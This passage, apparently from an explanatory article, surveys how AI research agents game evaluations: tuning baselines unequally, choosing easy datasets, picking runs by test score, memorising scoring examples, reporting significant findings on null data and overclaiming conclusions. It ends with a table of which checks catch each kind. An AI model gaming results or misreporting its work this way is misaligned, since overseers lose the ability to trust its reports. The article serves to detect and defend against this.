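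Ding and colleagues point out that published code and data don't by themselves expose leaks, variation between seeds or unreported tuning. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that some ways of gaming an evaluation still pass a rerun on held-out data.

### Unequal tuning

Some of the unfairness in such a protocol comes from luck. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the best of 30 runs will average about 1.8 points above the mean even when the learning rate makes no difference. A baseline that the agent trained only once therefore starts about 1.8 points behind on average. If the checker repeats the whole search with fresh seeds, this advantage will remain, because the best of the 30 new runs will also benefit from luck.

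The checker can expose the fault by giving both methods the same number of trials, choosing the settings on validation data, and comparing the best version of each over several fresh seeds. At $2.50 per training run, the 29 missing baseline runs would cost $72.50. A cheaper first step is to look up the best published accuracy for the standard loss function on the same pictures. If other researchers have reached 82.8%, 81.0% isn't a fair baseline.

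### Easy benchmarks

An agent can also get a high score by choosing an easy test. The score will reproduce, because the checker uses the same datasets.

Luo and colleagues tested whether research systems do this. They built 20 datasets of coloured-shape sequences, from very easy to very hard. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run, then asked the system to choose four. In one version, the list also gave a "best published score" for each dataset, which the researchers set higher for the easier ones.

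The AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research ideas without the scores and 1,000 with them. It named its datasets in 308 of the first set and 350 of the second.

| Difficulty of the chosen datasets | With published scores | Without published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

Without the scores, the choices were split almost evenly, but with them, almost half were easy datasets. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy or hard datasets, but it favored the first four on the list, picking them in 82.4% of its selections with the scores and 79.6% without.

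A paper based on the plans The AI Scientist v2 wrote in this test would report flattering accuracies, and a rerun would confirm them, whatever the reason the system chose datasets with high published scores. I wouldn't conclude that it chose them to get easy results. A high published score leaves little room for a new record, so a system trying to beat earlier work might do better to avoid those datasets. The system may have taken a high score as a sign that a dataset was well established. It also only wrote plans and ran no experiments.

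The best protection is for someone else to choose the datasets, or draw them at random from a list, before the agent has any results. If the agent has already chosen them, the checker can try a very simple method on the same datasets. If the simple method scores 95%, a score of 96% is weak evidence that the agent's method is good.

### Metrics that don't fit the question

Suppose 9,500 of the 10,000 test pictures show trucks. A program that labels every picture "truck" is 95% accurate, and every reproduction will confirm that figure. The figure is correct, but accuracy is the wrong metric for testing whether the program can recognise anything else.

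Luo and colleagues also tested whether the two systems chose whichever metric looked better. They defined two versions of accuracy that give some sequences more weight than others:

weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢaᵢ / Σ cᵢ,

where aᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets sequence *i* right and 0 if it doesn't. In the shape version, cᵢ is the number of different shapes in the sequence, and in the colour version it is the number of different colours. The researchers then flipped some test labels so that one version would come out lower. When they flipped labels on sequences with many shapes, a simple classifier scored 68.0% on the shape version and 71.5% on the colour version. A dishonest choice was therefore worth more than three points.

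Neither system consistently chose the higher figure. The order of the instructions affected what Agent Laboratory reported. When they listed the shape version first, it reported only that version in all 20 runs, even where that version gave the lower figure. When they listed the colour version first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither version in 16 of its 40 runs and used other measures, including some it had made up. These choices don't look like attempts to inflate the results, but a reader who saw only one of the metrics could still be misled by more than three points.

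Agents can also satisfy a metric in ways its designer didn't intend. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two agents worked on recordings of Quran recitation with the same instructions. One built a general method, while the other minimised its error by memorising the examples used to score it. Rerunning its program on those examples would have confirmed the low error. The memorising stopped once the researchers added a paragraph to the instructions saying that they would also use held-out data.

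### Test examples the model has already seen

The data used in a language model's or downloaded classifier's original training (*pretraining*) may have included the test examples. Deleting old outputs and using a clean machine won't fix this, because the answers are stored in the model. A reimplementation that starts from the same model has them too.

In the loss-function study, this kind of contamination would matter most for the headline accuracy. If both classifiers start from the same downloaded model, both scores will be too high, but the gap between them may still be roughly right. If only the new classifier starts from that model, the gap is misleading too.

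Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the task with coloured shapes, but they have since released their code and data, so newer models may have trained on them. A checker can still write a new hidden rule and generate fresh sequences in minutes. For ordinary pictures, the checker has to train both classifiers from scratch or collect new pictures.

### Attempts that the paper leaves out

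A checker who runs several new seeds and averages all the scores exposes a result that was only the best of 40 runs. But if the paper's method is "train 40 classifiers and keep the one with the highest test accuracy", a faithful reimplementation repeats the selection and gets about 83% again.

To find out how research systems select their results, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects by the two systems and picked five experiments from each. They ranked the five from best to worst, so that the best experiment had the highest training, validation and test scores. Then they made a second copy in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran each system's selection mechanism to pick an experiment from each copy, ten times per project.

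| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A mechanism that ignored test scores would have made the same choices from both copies. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the lowest-ranked experiment, but chose it almost half the time once that experiment had the highest test score. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction but still chose the top-ranked experiment most often. A sensible researcher might also avoid an experiment that does well in validation and badly on the test, since the gap suggests a mistake, but the lowest-ranked experiment has an equally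 strange gap in the other direction, so this reasoning can't justify choosing it.

Both systems date from 2025, but newer agents also select their results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the effect of agents picking their best runs.

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". They counted a finding as significant if its p-value was 0.05 or less. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no effect, so an analysis fixed in advance would be significant in only 5% of such datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant finding 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Picking the best of 15 independent tests would give about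 the same rate as Opus 5.5, and the best of 41 would match GPT-6.1-Sol. Rerunning the agent's code on the same data returns the same p-value.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent as well as its code. After the agent has chosen an analysis, they reset it and give it the same instructions with many random subsamples of the data. They also run the chosen analysis on each subsample to see whether its result looks favourable there. From these runs they estimate

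λ = Pr(agent chooses the analysis | its result looks favourable) / Pr(agent chooses the analysis).

If the results don't influence the choice of analysis, λ is 1. If the agent is more likely to choose an analysis when its result is favourable, λ is larger, and by Bayes' rule the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. In a test on data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its search. With λ = 2.42, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

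The method needs many runs of the agent. It corrects for selection by the agent but not by a person, so it assumes that the operator didn't change the instructions after looking at the results. Selection also varies between agents. On a well-known minimum-wage dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis.

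When the agent has selected a program instead of a statistical analysis, a simpler check is to test the program on new tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes three modified coding agents that each showed a gain in a first round of tests. On new tasks, their gains were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and even the largest didn't pass the planned statistical test.

Fixing the plan in advance, as an expected-run manifest does, prevents some of this selection. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists other choices to fix, such as the model version, the tasks and the number of samples, and names undisclosed pilot studies as a problem. But a registered plan is reliable only if nobody could have tried it already. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that researchers can run a released language model at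 any time, revise the analysis and only then register it. It proposes registering the analysis for the next model, which researchers can't yet run.

### Claims wider than the evidence

Bai and colleagues describe an agent that searched for the part of a language model responsible for a particular grammatical task. The part it identified retained −4.2% of the model's performance on the task, which means it did slightly worse than nothing. The agent still concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. A rerun that returned −4.2% would count as a successful reproduction of the result.

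An agent can also shift its conclusion while leaving its numbers alone, and recomputing the numbers would not reveal this. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the result that best fitted a hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The first agent mostly skewed its verdicts instead, and in one run it loosened its own threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. This is some evidence that agents don't always search for favourable numbers.

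Agents may simply misread their results. *Open-Endedness Bench* includes 150 logged experiments in which agents tried to improve chip designs. Of the results that the agents read as improvements, 29% were actual improvements, compared with 20% of those they read as no improvement, so the agents' readings gave little information about which designs were better.

Replication on new data is the most direct test of a broad claim. Bai and colleagues' checking agent tests findings on other models and new examples. The human experts thought some of these tests were too shallow, such as checking only whether the early layers of another model had a similar function. They also found 20 problems of interpretation and scope that the agent missed. In one case, a report gave +0.13 as a neuron's importance across a set of language tasks, but the figure came from translation alone.

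A lab can avoid much of this by requiring narrower claims. "The new loss function raised accuracy by 2.0 points for this classifier on this dataset" needs far less evidence than "the new loss function improves image classification".

### Don't human researchers do the same?

Weak baselines, convenient datasets and unreported failures are all common in human research. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers that found at least one inconsistency in roughly half the papers. Selection can also happen without intent to mislead. When 42 teams of researchers analysed the same data on immigration and support for welfare, those who favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support, and those who opposed it tended to find the reverse.

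*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) repeated the exercise with agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave each agent a paragraph describing its views and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. The gap between the two groups of agents was 72% of the gap between the human groups. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes.

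Across this question and three others, 137 of 160 reports (86%) passed a review by another AI model. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and in 31 of those, most of the experts assigned to the report found no major error. These pass rates are rough, because the reviewers saw only a summary of each analysis and the human experts often disagreed with one another. But the summaries were about as detailed as a typical published paper.

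Agents make it practical to run an analysis many times and report only the best result. Each analysis in this experiment took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so anyone with $168 could commission 100 and publish the most convenient one. A human team that spends months on one analysis can't do that. Someone who wants a high score can also take advantage of random variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that when the same agent repeated a coding benchmark under identical conditions, its scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. The best of 100 such runs would average about 3.8 points above the true score.

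Quick attempts also encourage agents to test less promising ideas. Suppose a person has time to test ten well-chosen loss functions, of which three work. If the test detects 80% of real improvements and wrongly accepts 5% of useless ideas, the person would make 2.4 real discoveries and 0.35 false ones on average, so 87% of the discoveries would be real. An agent might test 1,000 loss functions, of which ten work. With the same test, it would make 8 real discoveries and 49.5 false ones on average, so only 14% would be real. Rerunning the code on the same data would confirm nearly all of these discoveries, both real and false. Repeating the test on new data would leave about 6.4 real discoveries and 2.5 false ones, so 72% would be real.

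False results can also spread faster. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that an AI system can generate and evaluate hundreds or thousands of hypotheses before the usual corrections catch up. If later agents build on the false results, the errors will affect more than the original papers.

But agents also make selection easier to measure, because they can repeat a study with no memory of the first attempt, which a human researcher can't do. Miao and colleagues have agents analyze the same data many times and use the results to estimate an *m-value*, the probability that another reasonable analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme. When they applied the method to the immigration study done by human researchers, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. The estimate depends on the agents trying the full range of reasonable analyses, which they may not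 do if they all share the same habits.

### Which checks catch which gaming

The table applies five checks to the six kinds of gaming in the loss-function study. It assumes the logs are complete and the checker can carry out the experiment. A script that prints a fixed number counts as code that doesn't match the paper. An easy benchmark or an ill-suited metric belongs in the last row, because the score is correct but the conclusion drawn from it is too broad.

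| Gaming | Logs, snapshots and manifest | Rerun | Reimplementation | Hidden test data | Human spot check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No run produced the number | **Catches:** no finished run has that score | **Catches:** the code returns another number or crashes | **Sometimes:** it gives about 81%, but the checker's own mistake could explain that | **Catches:** the real classifier scores about 81% | **Sometimes:** the checker may trace a different number |
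| Test labels leaked into training | **Sometimes:** Luo and colleagues' auditor flagged 83% of leaks | **Misses:** the same code repeats the leak | **Sometimes:** the new code may reuse the faulty data | **Catches:** memorised answers don't help, if the hidden pictures were never public | **Sometimes:** Shenoy and colleagues' auditors fully identified 17% of planted faults of all kinds |
| Best of 40 seeds | **Sometimes:** all 40 scores are there, but the same auditor flagged only 67% of such cases | **Sometimes:** fresh seeds give about 81%, the winning seed gives 83.0% | **Sometimes:** it gives about 81%, unless the described method includes the selection | **Misses:** the winning classifier really is better than average | **Sometimes:** the checker has to ask for the other 39 scores |
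| Poorly tuned baseline | **Sometimes:** they show unequal effort but not its effect | **Misses:** both scores come out the same | **Sometimes:** only if the checker tunes both methods equally | **Misses:** both classifiers get accurate scores | **Sometimes:** the checker has to notice the default settings |
| Code doesn't match the paper | **Sometimes:** an AI judge found mismatches in 90 of 135 submissions, but nobody knows how many it missed | **Misses:** the same code gives the same number | **Catches:** the gain disappears if the undescribed part produced it | **Sometimes:** it exposes a printed number but not an undescribed step | **Sometimes:** the checker reads only part of the code |
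| Claim broader than the evidence | **Sometimes:** only if the agent tried other datasets and left them out | **Misses:** the number is correct | **Misses:** new code on the same data gives the same number | **Misses:** the hidden pictures come from the same collection | **Sometimes:** Bai and colleagues' experts found 20 problems of interpretation and scope that an agent missed |
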